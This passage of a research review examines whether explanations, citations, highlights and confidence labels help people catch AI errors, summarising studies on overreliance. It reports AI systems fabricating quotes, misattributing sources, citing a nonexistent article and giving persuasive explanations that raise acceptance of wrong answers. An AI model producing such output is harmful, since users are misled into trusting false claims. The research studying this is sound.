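| Text shown one step at a time, with coloured values | 80.6% | about 60 seconds |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | about 60 seconds |
| Graph linking each value to the next | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

With the graph, participants found more errors in about 10 percent less time. This is good evidence that layout alone can make checking easier, because the reasoning was the same in every format. But the researchers had told participants to check, and 450 of the 500 solutions in the pool contained a planted error, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. The experiment shows what happens when C falls while p stays high, and most chatbot users are probably less suspicious.

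*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested highlights that language models added to facts in a question and to the places in the answer that used them. The highlights cut the average checking time from 62 to 47 seconds and helped people recognise correct answers. When the answer was wrong, however, the highlights tended to make people believe it was right. The shorter time could mean that checking became easier, that people did less of it, or both.

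### Answers that are cheap or expensive to check

How much an aid can reduce the effort of checking depends on the task. Finding two numbers that multiply to 391 takes some trial and error, but anyone can quickly check that 17 × 23 is correct. There is no similar check for a forecast.

| Task | What an aid can show | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Find a way out of a maze | A path | Follow it and look for crossed walls |
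| Answer a factual question | A quoted passage | Read it and judge the source |
| Solve a sum | The working | Go through each step |
| Decide whether a film review is positive | The phrases that influenced the AI most | Read the whole review |
| Predict whether a defendant will reoffend | The factors that influenced the AI most | Wait for the outcome |
| Summarise many papers | References | Read the papers, including relevant ones the AI left out |

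Highlighted text can work as an aid for one task and fail for another, as two examples from Fok and Weld show. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm settles the question. In the other example, a film reviewer praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. If an AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise, it gives a plausible reason for a wrong answer. The source also has to be trusted, because a passage from one of the fake articles that Full Fact found would be just as quick to read but wouldn't verify the answer.

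Even a maze path is good evidence for only some claims. A path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one hardly helps. Fok and Weld suggest that the AI could show the shortest path to each exit, but the user would still have to trust that each path was the shortest.

Whether a forecast is correct may depend on things that neither the person nor the AI can see. Two people can submit identical loan applications, and one may repay the loan while the other defaults. An explanation could reveal an obvious flaw in the AI's reasoning, but it could not confirm the prediction for either applicant.

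A summary of many papers is hard to check for a different reason. A reader can look up any single reference, but to judge whether the summary is fair, she has to know the rest of the literature, and learning it is the work she hoped to avoid. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI system for literature reviews, people who expected to save more time were more willing to accept unverified output, though the correlation was modest (0.30).

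Aids can sometimes help even when they don't make an answer easy to verify. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies and found that explanations reliably improved people's decisions about deceptive texts but barely improved their judgments of whether a text was positive or negative. This doesn't refute Fok and Weld, who set the stricter standard that the person and the AI must do better together than either does alone.

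### Do people really weigh costs and benefits?

Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh whether to open a link largely subconsciously, and don't claim that they multiply probabilities by losses first. They predict only that people on average will check more when checking is easier or a correct answer is worth more.

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, similarly said that how much they checked depended on the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Catching an AI citing an article that did not exist raised p in the formula for one participant, who said it "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to verify things.

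The theory is harder to defend when something other than costs and evidence affects people's decisions. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), financial incentives made participants more likely to override AI advice, as the theory predicts. But seeing the advice made them less willing to admit they didn't know the answer, and the incentives barely changed this.

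A friendly tone can also matter. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants were given chatbots and fact-checking tools, and 87 percent used at least one of the tools. Participants still agreed with wrong information more often when it came from a warm chatbot than from a less warm one. The formula can describe this as a fall in p, but it can't predict which chatbot features will cause one.

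People may also copy how others use AI. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates this influence. Making answers easier to check did not solve overreliance in the simulation, because users still saw others accept answers unchecked. When users could see others checking, nearly all of them began to check. The result depends on how strongly the modellers assumed that people copy each other, and they have not yet fitted the model to data from real users.

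## The case that transparency aids persuade more than they inform

Critics point out that software can attach an explanation, a highlight or a link to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one. Someone who can't tell whether an answer is right may judge it by what comes with it, and an answer with reasons looks better supported than one without them. If an aid makes every answer look a little better, people accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones, as the user did in the made-up example of 100 answers, where c fell and d′ barely changed.

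The main experiments behind this view recorded people's decisions as well as their ratings. They also suggest three reasons why people with an aid might miss errors. A crowded display may draw attention away from the error, people may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, and following an explanation may feel like having checked the answer. These reasons call for different remedies. A simpler display would help people who overlook an error in the clutter, but not people who assume the AI is competent because it gives an explanation.

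### More agreement with right and wrong answers

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier experiments where explanations improved people's decisions, the AI was usually far more accurate than the people. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people with the AI's help were right 75 percent of the time, while the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time. Even an explanation with no useful content could therefore have improved people's results by making them agree with the AI more often.

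Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews of each kind and on 13 of the 20 logic questions. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

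On the beer reviews, people were right 89 percent of the time with confidence scores alone and 88 percent when the AI's answer was explained. The other two tasks showed no significant difference either. But these averages combined two opposite changes, because explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and, on the beer reviews and the logic questions, less accurate when it was wrong.

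For the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly, so the AI's mistakes were easy to see. Participants also learned after every review whether they had been right, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that people saw the AI fail and began to ignore it. So explanations don't necessarily stop people from noticing errors they would have recognised anyway. The results for wrong answers also come from only eight reviews of each kind and seven logic questions.

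Better explanations did not solve the problem. One of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases by hand for some participants. On the beer reviews, 70 percent of these participants found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only confidence scores, but the first group's decisions were not significantly more accurate.

More recent experiments with explanations in ordinary language show a similar pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. The effect was not significantly different for wrong advice, and the researchers warned against taking the gain as evidence that people could tell good advice from bad.

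Whether such an effect helps people depends on the AI's accuracy. Consider a question with two possible answers, where rejecting wrong advice means giving the right answer. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and an aid raises acceptance by *x* percentage points whether the AI is right or wrong, accuracy changes by

x × a − x × (1 − a) = x × (2a − 1)

If *x* is 5, people gain 4 points when the AI is right 90 percent of the time, gain nothing when it is right 50 percent of the time, and lose 1 point when it is right 40 percent of the time.

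The style of an explanation can also affect how often people follow the AI. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared bare predictions with explanations a language model wrote in neutral, mildly persuasive and extremely persuasive styles. People followed the AI more often with neutral or mildly persuasive explanations, but the style made no significant difference to their accuracy. This increase tapered off with the extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

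### Errors in a crowded display

An aid can also give people so much to look at that they overlook errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 crowd workers estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. Some saw a "clear" model, which showed its whole calculation, with a dollar value for each bathroom, square foot and so on, while others saw a "black box", which showed only the prediction.

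To test whether people would catch the model's errors, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People with the clear model could see the $350,000 on the screen, but in three of the four experiments their price estimates were closer to the inflated price than those of people with the black box.

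| Experiment | People compared | How much closer people with the clear model stayed to the wrong price | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 998 | 0.19 | .003 |
| 2. Prices divided by ten | 598 | 0.34 | < .001 |
| 3. People gave their own price first | 802 | 0.01 | .85 |
| 4. No warning | 397 | 0.37 | < .001 |
| 4. Warning about the unusual layout | 403 | 0.00 | .996 |

The differences are in standard deviations, calculated from the reported test results. By the usual conventions, they range from nothing to small or moderate.

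People's estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms could be compared with its selling price. In the first two experiments, people with the black box estimated that price more accurately than people with the clear model, and people with no model were more accurate than both.

The second experiment showed that the effect did not depend on New York's unusually high prices. In the third, participants priced all the apartments themselves before they saw the model, and the effect disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested that people had noticed the odd layout while working out their own price, whereas in the earlier experiments the numbers in the clear model had distracted them from it.

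In the fourth experiment, the clear model still made people worse at correcting the price when they got no warning. That experiment left out a step that could have explained the earlier results. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction, and their guess stayed on the screen while they gave their own price. People with the clear model guessed well, so for the unusual apartment they had a number in front of them that was much too high.

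Half of the participants in the fourth experiment saw a red message about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account. The warnings moved people away from the wrong price by about a third of a standard deviation on average, and the clear model no longer put people at a disadvantage. The result was less decisive for a second invented apartment, which had the same rooms in only 350 square feet. The difference between the clear model and the black box fell from 0.35 to 0.17, which could easily be chance.

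The warnings are good evidence that many people had overlooked the layout, but weaker evidence that clutter was the reason, because a message about the exact problem would also help someone who had noticed the layout and trusted the model anyway. The researchers saw no strong sign that the number of features in the model affected how well people corrected its mistakes. If clutter were the whole explanation, people should have missed the error more often when the display had eight dollar values than when it had two.

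Trust doesn't explain the results well either. In the first experiment, people were slightly more confident in the clear model with two features than in the black box with eight. In the second, their confidence in the two models did not differ significantly, but the clear model interfered with error correction at least as much. Distraction therefore remains the best explanation. It also fits the comments of the IBM employees in 2024 who felt overwhelmed by source marks.

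### Explanations as a sign of competence

People who don't study an explanation may still take its presence as a sign that the system is capable. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and participants could change their answers after seeing an AI's recommendation. For 102 of them, the AI also showed how features of the car had influenced its answer. The researchers altered some of the AI's input data so that it was wrong half the time, no better than chance.

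Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed, and how responsible they held it for the results. Matschak and colleagues then estimated how these ratings related to the number of times participants gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

| Link from perceived transparency to following wrong advice | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through belief in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
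| Through holding the AI responsible | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

The negative estimate means that, among people who gave the AI the same ratings for competence and responsibility, those who found it more transparent tended to follow wrong advice less often. But people who found the AI transparent usually also found it competent and held it responsible for the results. Both beliefs were linked with following wrong advice more often, and together these links outweighed the reduction. Neither belief was significantly linked with switching to the AI's answer when it was right.

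These results support the idea that people read an explanation as a sign of competence, but they don't show that seeing the AI as competent made people follow its advice. The researchers randomly assigned explanations, not beliefs about competence. Since participants gave their ratings at the end, some may have rated the AI as competent because they had already followed its advice. Seeing explanations was also only weakly correlated with following wrong advice (0.105), which could be chance in a group of 200.

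### When people know how accurate the AI is

Instead of leaving people to guess at an AI's competence from its explanations, developers could tell them its real accuracy. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) tested this in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, with 645 people who had no medical training. Participants searched 200 mammograms, 12 of which showed a cancer. Most had help from a simulated AI that drew red boxes around suspicious areas. Depending on the group, the AI boxed 33, 67 or 83 percent of the cancers. Kunar and colleagues told half of the participants who had this help their group's percentage in advance.

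On average, people who knew the percentage had a lower d′, meaning they were less able to tell images with a cancer from images without one. Their response criterion, c, also shifted towards saying that cancer was present. They raised more false alarms but missed about as many cancers as people who did not know the percentage.

Kunar and colleagues suggest that the accuracy information may have led people to trust the AI too much, or that people who learned of a low accuracy stopped using it. The second explanation fits the false alarms better. False alarms rose only in the groups with 33 and 67 percent accuracy, but if people had taken the percentage as a recommendation, it should have affected the 83 percent group most. People who knew that the accuracy was 33 or 67 percent also raised about as many false alarms as a comparison group with no AI.

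The percentage may have misled people because it described only the images with a cancer. In every version, the AI left 141 of the 188 healthy images unmarked. Even in the 33 percent version, only 4 of the 145 unmarked images contained a cancer, compared with 8 of the 55 marked ones. So the AI was useful for ruling out cancer, and people who ignored it because of its low percentage lost that help. The experiment shows that true information about an AI can make decisions worse, but is weak evidence that it persuaded people to follow the AI.

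A blunt warning can reduce overreliance on AI more than a percentage can. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) found that a mild statement about the drawbacks of a cancer-detection AI had no effect on overreliance, while a stronger warning reduced it.

### When following an explanation feels like checking

A person who has made the effort to follow an explanation to the end may feel that she has checked the answer. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for this, from a hiring experiment with 218 people that used explanations meant to expose errors.

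Participants rated how suitable six applicants were for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. For each applicant, they saw a CV and the AI's estimate of suitability, from 0 to 100 percent. Three estimates were accurate, and the researchers made the other three 40 percent too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how the applicant's work experience, education, final grade, office software skills and English had raised or lowered the estimate.

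The charts contained clues to the mistakes. One showed an applicant's final grade and English skills counting against him, although his CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English. Hunsicker and colleagues expected people to compare the chart with the CV and realise that the estimate was wrong. Instead, people who saw the charts stayed about a third of a standard deviation closer to the wrong estimates than people who didn't. When the estimates were accurate, the charts made no significant difference.

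People did notice that something was wrong. Across both groups, their ratings differed from the wrong estimates by 27 points on average and from the accurate ones by 15. The charts reduced this correction.

People with charts also said they understood the system better, averaging 3.04 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.58 for those without. But they didn't trust the AI more or rate it as more competent, so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the harm. These results fit better with the idea that the charts felt like a check than with the idea that they made the AI look competent.

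The evidence is still indirect. The researchers did not record whether participants compared the charts with the CVs, and the result came from an exploratory analysis after their main prediction about explanations failed. Hunsicker and colleagues also say people may have taken the charts as a sign of openness, which the questions about competence would not have measured.

Longer explanations may add to people's false sense of having checked an answer, which could matter for reasoning traces. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations from a language model raised people's confidence in its answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The extra text may give people more to follow but no more to check, though they may also take length as a sign of expertise.

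Comments from participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiment suggest that few people use explanations to look for errors. In the sample of comments analysed, 138 people mentioned using the explanations. Only 17 comments described using them to check the AI's reasoning, and 29 described using them to get through the text faster.

### Explanations that offer nothing to check against

Supporters of transparency aids can accept these results and reply that most of the aids gave people nothing to check the answer against. The dollar values in the clear model did not show what the apartment was worth, the features of a car did not show its market price, and an accuracy of 67 percent did not show whether a particular image contained cancer.

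The logic questions are an even clearer example. One of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for each answer option, including the wrong ones, so when the AI was wrong, people saw the best short case for its answer. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations should be "informative, instead of just convincing". Two of them, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, later developed this idea into their argument about verification.

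The hiring experiment is harder to dismiss in this way. The CV was on the same page as the estimate, and the chart named five facts to look up in it. A participant could see within seconds that the AI had counted fluent English as a weakness. Supporters can reply that participants still couldn't verify the overall estimate, because a CV doesn't show whether someone is 20 or 60 percent suitable for a job. The values treated as correct were averages of six graduate students' opinions. Even so, participants who saw the chart had evidence that the AI was wrong and were shown where to find it, yet they corrected its estimates less than people who had the CV but no chart.

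Some studies of citations are more encouraging. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while clickable sources made people more likely to accept correct suggestions and less likely to accept incorrect ones. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made claims about a dataset and cited the steps of the analysis behind them. In one experiment, the citations tended to make correct claims seem more accurate to participants than they did without an explanation. In another, the citations appeared to make incorrect claims seem less accurate. If the citations had only made the chatbot look more competent, incorrect claims would have seemed more accurate too.

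## Whether people open the sources they are given

A link makes checking easier only for readers who follow it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues recorded how often people took even a first step towards following one. They built a website where 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions on any subject. Some people saw answers without citations, while others saw one or five numbered citations after each answer. Moving the mouse over a number showed the address of a web page.

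The 197 people who had citations did this for 193 of 1,976 answers, or about one in ten, and more than half of them never did it. Ding and colleagues count it as checking, although an address shows only where a page is, not whether it supports the answer. People probably read a source for far fewer answers.

These participants had little reason to check the answers, because they had made up their questions for a paid task and a missed error would hardly have affected them. The website also recorded only mouse movements over the citations, so a participant who looked something up in another browser tab would count as not having checked.

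### What people do and what they say they do

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults. They used answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, such as whether gun control leads to more or less crime and how often adults need vaccines. A group of 785 people saw the answers with clickable links, and a comparison group saw the same answers without links.

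People with links clicked 0.33 more times per page than people without them. This figure includes all clicks on the page, even those on the rating scales, so it doesn't show how many links people opened. If the extra clicks were all on links, people opened about one link for every three answers. People with links also spent about six seconds longer on each page. The extra time was greatest on the first three questions and then shrank, which suggests that some people tried the links at the start and lost interest.

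People report more checking when researchers ask about their habits. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Only 39 said they never verified its answers, 14 said they always did, and the rest, almost 95 percent, said they did some of the time. Their most common methods included looking for more information online and reviewing the sources the chatbot gave. Asking the chatbot how confident it was was among the least common.

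The survey is consistent with the low figure from Ding and colleagues, because someone who looks at the sources for one answer in ten does verify "some of the time". People may also exaggerate how often they check, since checking sounds responsible. But they can check an answer without opening its links, by searching elsewhere or asking someone who knows the subject.

Respondents' average ratings of two statements about fact-checking were near the middle of a scale from 1 to 5. They gave 3.12 to the statement that they don't fact-check unless the information seems obviously false, and 2.92 to the statement that fact-checking takes too much time. About 39 percent said an important or high-stakes subject prompted them to double-check. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users, one of whom said she would click a source but probably not if she was in a rush.

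### Trust in answers whose sources stay closed

If most people don't open the links, the links can affect them only by being there. In a study by Ding and colleagues, participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10 and gave higher ratings to answers with citations. Five citations did not raise trust significantly more than one.

For some participants, the researchers replaced the relevant citations with random ones taken from other people's questions. Trust was lower with random citations than with relevant ones. The abstract states that even random citations raised trust compared with no citations, but the main text gives little support for this. Its direct comparison covers only the answers with random citations that people had checked. These had an average trust rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, and the difference was not significant.

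Ding and colleagues found the relevant citations by searching Google for the text of ChatGPT's answer and taking the top results. ChatGPT had not used these pages to write the answer, and some may not have supported it.

The analysis also overstates the certainty of the effect of citations. To compare zero, one and five citations, the researchers treated about 3,040 ratings as if each came from a different person, although each participant gave about ten. Some people give high ratings to everything, so ten ratings from one person provide less information than ten ratings from ten people. If two ratings by the same person correlated at 0.3, for example, the test statistic would shrink from 10.2 to about 2.8, just below the 3.0 needed for significance.

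Li and Aral's larger experiment gives a better estimate of how much links raise trust. People rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy an answer was, each from 1 to 7. Links raised the average of these five ratings by 0.09 points. The researchers randomly shuffled the group assignments 500 times to see how often chance alone would produce such a difference, which gave a p-value of .03. The effect is therefore probably real, but tiny. People were also slightly more willing to share an answer with a friend if it had links.

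Reference numbers in the IBM study raised trust more than eight times as much, on a scale of the same length. Li and Aral also found that highlighting uncertain statements lowered trust by 0.16 points, whereas the highlights in the IBM study raised it. The experiments differed in their questions and in how they measured trust. But Li and Aral showed each person only one kind of display, so their results strengthen the suspicion that much of the rise in the IBM study came from the order in which people saw the designs.

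#### Broken and irrelevant links

Li and Aral also tested whether people would notice bad links. For seven of the nine questions, they made a second version of the answer with one link replaced. In five of these answers the new link was broken, and in the other two it led to an irrelevant page. Each person in the group with links saw some answers with a bad link and some without.

The bad links changed trust by −0.02 points, with a 95 percent range of about −0.05 to 0.01. This shows that one bad link can go unnoticed, as we would expect if few people click. Each altered answer had only one bad link and its text stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react if every link were false, or if the links were attached to an invented claim. The result is narrower than Li and Aral's conclusion that links raise trust even when they are invalid or invented.

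One of the nine searches was for government policies to fight inflation. Google's answer wrongly included higher government spending and lower taxes, which are ways to fight deflation, and cited an article about how governments fight deflation. Anyone who opened the article could have seen the problem from its title. Yet this was one of only three questions on which links significantly raised trust.

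#### Sources that nobody could open

Warren and colleagues tested how source icons affect people who cannot open the sources. They showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot conversation about snake plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose of 500 milligrams instead of 100.

Some participants saw only the answer. Others saw it with source icons, a confidence label, a more prominent confidence bubble, a confidence percentage, or source icons combined with wording such as "Plant experts agree". Participants had to look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds before rating it.

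None of these indicators significantly increased perceived accuracy or trust compared with the plain answer. The type of indicator accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in people's ratings. People trusted answers with source icons or confidence labels slightly more than answers with percentages. The differences may be small partly because participants saw a single conversation and didn't have to act on the answer.

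Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave right answers an average accuracy rating of 3.78 and wrong answers 3.63. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, its level mattered about as much as the truth:

| Answers with a confidence indicator | Average rating of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right | 3.77 |
| Wrong | 3.62 |
| High confidence | 3.77 |
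| Low confidence | 3.62 |

The researchers found that the effect of the confidence level did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so a high-confidence label seems to have made wrong answers look better about as much as it did right ones.

Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was right and asked about trust again. The differences between indicators were no longer significant, which is unsurprising because people who know an answer is wrong don't need a hint about it. The answer's correctness now accounted for almost half of the variation in trust. However, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence indicator, compared with 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one.

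### Doubt as a reason to look, and as a result of looking

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people trusted an answer less if they had looked at its citations. Their abstract describes this as a decrease in trust when people checked, but the experiment found only a correlation. People may lose trust in an answer when they look at a cited address and find an irrelevant website, or they may look because they already doubt the answer. Participants rated each answer only once, so the researchers could not see whether a participant's trust changed after looking.

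The researchers' theory favours the second explanation. It builds on the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust, in which trusting someone means not monitoring them. A person who trusts a mechanic, for example, leaves the car at the garage and goes home. On this view, looking at a citation is a sign of distrust.

If doubt makes people check sources, an aid could increase checking by showing them what to doubt. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* with 26 creative professionals, including journalists, documentary makers and game designers. Participants developed climate-related stories with an AI system that drew on 162 research documents. The system gave them quotes from these documents, each with a numbered badge that opened the source.

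Everyone worked for 20 minutes with each of two versions, one with only the badges and one that also had a coloured underline beneath each quote. The underline was green if the quote closely matched the source, yellow for a partial match and red for a weak one. Clicking a quote in this second version opened the document at the right passage.

| Average per person | Badges only | With coloured underlines | p |
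|---|---|---|---|
| Times the mouse hovered over a citation | 3.46 | 21.35 | < .001 |
| Sources opened | 1.77 | 2.58 | .26 |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.58 | 5.11 | .04 |
| Rated ease of verification, from 1 to 7 | 5.19 | 5.38 | .67 |
| Information overload, from 1 to 7 | 2.15 | 2.88 | .07 |

The sixfold rise in hovers came from the underlines, which only the coloured version had and which accounted for 525 of its 555 hovers. Hovers on the badges fell from about 90 to 30 across the whole group. The underlines covered much more of the screen than the badges, so people may have moved the mouse over some of them while reading.

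Opening a source is better evidence of checking, and the change was modest. The number of people who opened at least one source rose from 11 to 17, but the average number of sources opened did not rise significantly. With only 26 participants, the experiment could easily have been too small to detect a useful increase. Participants did look at sources for under 30 seconds significantly more often.

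People engaged more with the citations but did not rate verification as easier, which Xu and colleagues call a "verification paradox". They suggest that the colours prompted people to check without realising they were checking. A simpler explanation is that most of the extra activity was not checking. Someone may glance at a green line and feel reassured about a quote without learning anything new about what the source says.

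The colours did draw attention to the right places. Among the 18 people who hovered over both low- and high-confidence underlines, each low-confidence underline received 3.24 hovers on average, compared with 0.86 for each high-confidence one. The researchers later reviewed all 84 quotes marked yellow or red and confirmed that 79 were incorrect. The AI had made up 37, attributed 36 to the wrong source, and presented six paraphrases as quotes.

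Xu and colleagues did not measure how many of these bad quotes participants noticed or kept out of their stories. They also can't say which feature produced the results, because only the coloured version had the clickable quotes and a three-dimensional map of the documents. Only six people clicked on anything in the map, so it probably mattered little, but the clickable quotes could have affected both trust and the number of sources opened.

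An AI system can also express doubt in words. In a pilot study presented at a workshop in November 2025, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park added "I'm not sure" to some of a chatbot's answers to quiz questions. Participants clicked to view the source for 70 percent of these answers and 30 percent of the others. The study had only six participants, but the difference is large and in the direction the theory predicts.

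Even the lower figure of 30 percent is three times the share of answers for which Ding and colleagues' participants looked at an address. In the study with the 30 percent figure, the questions were chosen to be unfamiliar and outside searches were forbidden, so participants could check an answer only by using the button. They also had to decide whether to adopt each answer as their own. People may open far more sources when they have to commit to an answer than when they only rate it.

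Signs of confidence may make people less likely to check. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said she would take high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", so she wouldn't need to. In their discussion, the researchers say that "some" interviewees read it this way, but they quote only one. Others thought confidence meant the probability that the answer was right, or how much of it came from the source. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

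Links can give a similar impression. Another interviewee said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". Someone who thinks this way takes the link as evidence that the chatbot has already checked the answer, and so has less reason to check it themselves.

Interviewees thought checking would be easier with excerpts from the source instead of bare links, and with each source connected to a particular claim. They also preferred details that expanded within the chat over pop-up windows. Warren and colleagues cite their own earlier work on fact-checking, which suggested that people engage more with evidence integrated in this way. An excerpt also means readers don't have to decide whether a link is worth opening.

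### What people gain when they do open a source

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied people who looked up information with an AI system. According to Warren and colleagues' summary, sources made people more confident in their own answers and seemed to make the AI more credible. People who verified the sources were better at judging when to rely on the AI, though they still accepted some wrong answers. This is encouraging for supporters of transparency aids, but people who verify sources may also be more careful in other ways.

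In a pilot study by Sohn and colleagues, half of the citations supported the answer and half led to real but unrelated pages. After opening a source, people adopted 58 percent of the answers with matching citations and 16 percent of those with unrelated ones, so they noticed the mismatch and responded to it.

But an answer with an unrelated citation was as likely to be right as any other, because the researchers made half of the chatbot's answers correct and balanced this across the conditions. People who rejected answers because of unrelated citations would have rejected many right ones. Sohn and colleagues do not report how many right and wrong answers people adopted, so their study can't show whether opening the sources improved accuracy.

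Their figures also imply that people who left the source closed adopted about 99 percent of the answers with unrelated citations and 62 percent of those with matching ones. People who have not opened a source can't know whether it matches, so something else must have caused this gap, perhaps chance or easier questions in one group. Whatever caused it could have distorted the other results too.

How much people gain from opening a source also depends on what they find there. The available measurements count different things:

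- Oumi's 56 percent for Gemini 3, the most recent figure, counts correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support.
- Sohn and colleagues cite a 2025 article for the claim that about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations fail to support the answer.
- In Xu and colleagues' study, at least 79 of 1,340 quotes, or about 6 percent, were wrong. The researchers did not review the quotes marked green.

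The last figure is probably low because the system searched a small, fixed collection of documents and the researchers had instructed it to quote them word for word. A chatbot that searches the whole web and summarises in its own words has more opportunities to make mistakes. An answer can also be "not fully supported" because of one minor detail, so Oumi's 56 percent does not mean that most links are useless.

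A reader who opens a link and doesn't find the claim it was cited for has to decide whether to reject the claim or keep searching, even if the claim is true. If this happens often, opening links becomes less worthwhile, and she may reasonably stop.

### How many sources people would have to open

A short calculation shows how the benefit to people who open a source compares with the harm to people who don't. Suppose people open the source for a share *q* of wrong answers. Opening it lowers the chance that they accept the wrong answer by *g* percentage points, compared with seeing no link. When they leave the link closed, it raises that chance by *h* points. Links then reduce overreliance only if

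q × g > (1 − q) × h

If a closed link raises acceptance of wrong answers by 5 points, people who open the source would have to improve by more than these amounts:

| Share of wrong answers whose source people open | Improvement needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 45 points |
| 25% | 15 points |
| 50% | 5 points |

In the made-up example of 100 answers, the user accepted 40 percent of the wrong ones without an aid, so she could not improve by 45 points. Even if she caught every error whenever she opened a source, she would have to open the sources of more than 11 percent of the wrong answers before links helped her overall.

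The 5 points are an assumption, because none of these experiments measured how much an unopened link changes the acceptance of wrong answers. The small effect on trust in Li and Aral's experiment suggests that the true figure could be lower. If it were 1 point, people who open one source in ten would need to improve by only 9 points.

The share *q* also covers only wrong answers. If people are more suspicious of answers that are wrong, they can open few links overall and still open many of those attached to wrong answers. Ding and colleagues did not report whether participants looked more often when ChatGPT was wrong. Xu and colleagues' red and yellow underlines directed attention to bad quotes, but only because software had already compared each quote with its source.

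## Whether the aid supplies evidence or a verdict

Some transparency aids supply evidence, such as the passage an answer came from, which the reader has to interpret. Others supply a verdict, usually a statement that the answer is right and why. Both are quicker to read than the whole source, but people who get only a verdict seem to miss many more errors than people who get evidence.

### Three ways to check the same answers

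Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, asked 162 people in the US to check information that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The AI had filled in five fields for each article: the location of the study, the technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. Participants marked each of the 15 answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers had replaced about 30 percent of the answers with plausible false ones written by a language model. For an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, the false answer gave the study's location as Alberta, Canada, instead of Scotland.

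Each participant could open one kind of aid next to an answer:

- the whole article as a PDF
- three paragraphs from the article, which software chose because they shared words with the answer
- a language model's explanation of the answer

Participants who were given the paragraphs or the explanation could not open the article. The researchers replaced participants who hardly used their aid, so the experiment measures how people judge answers after opening an aid, not how often they open one.

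| Average per group | Whole article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence in own judgements, from 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers, from 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Trust in the aid, from 1 to 7 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

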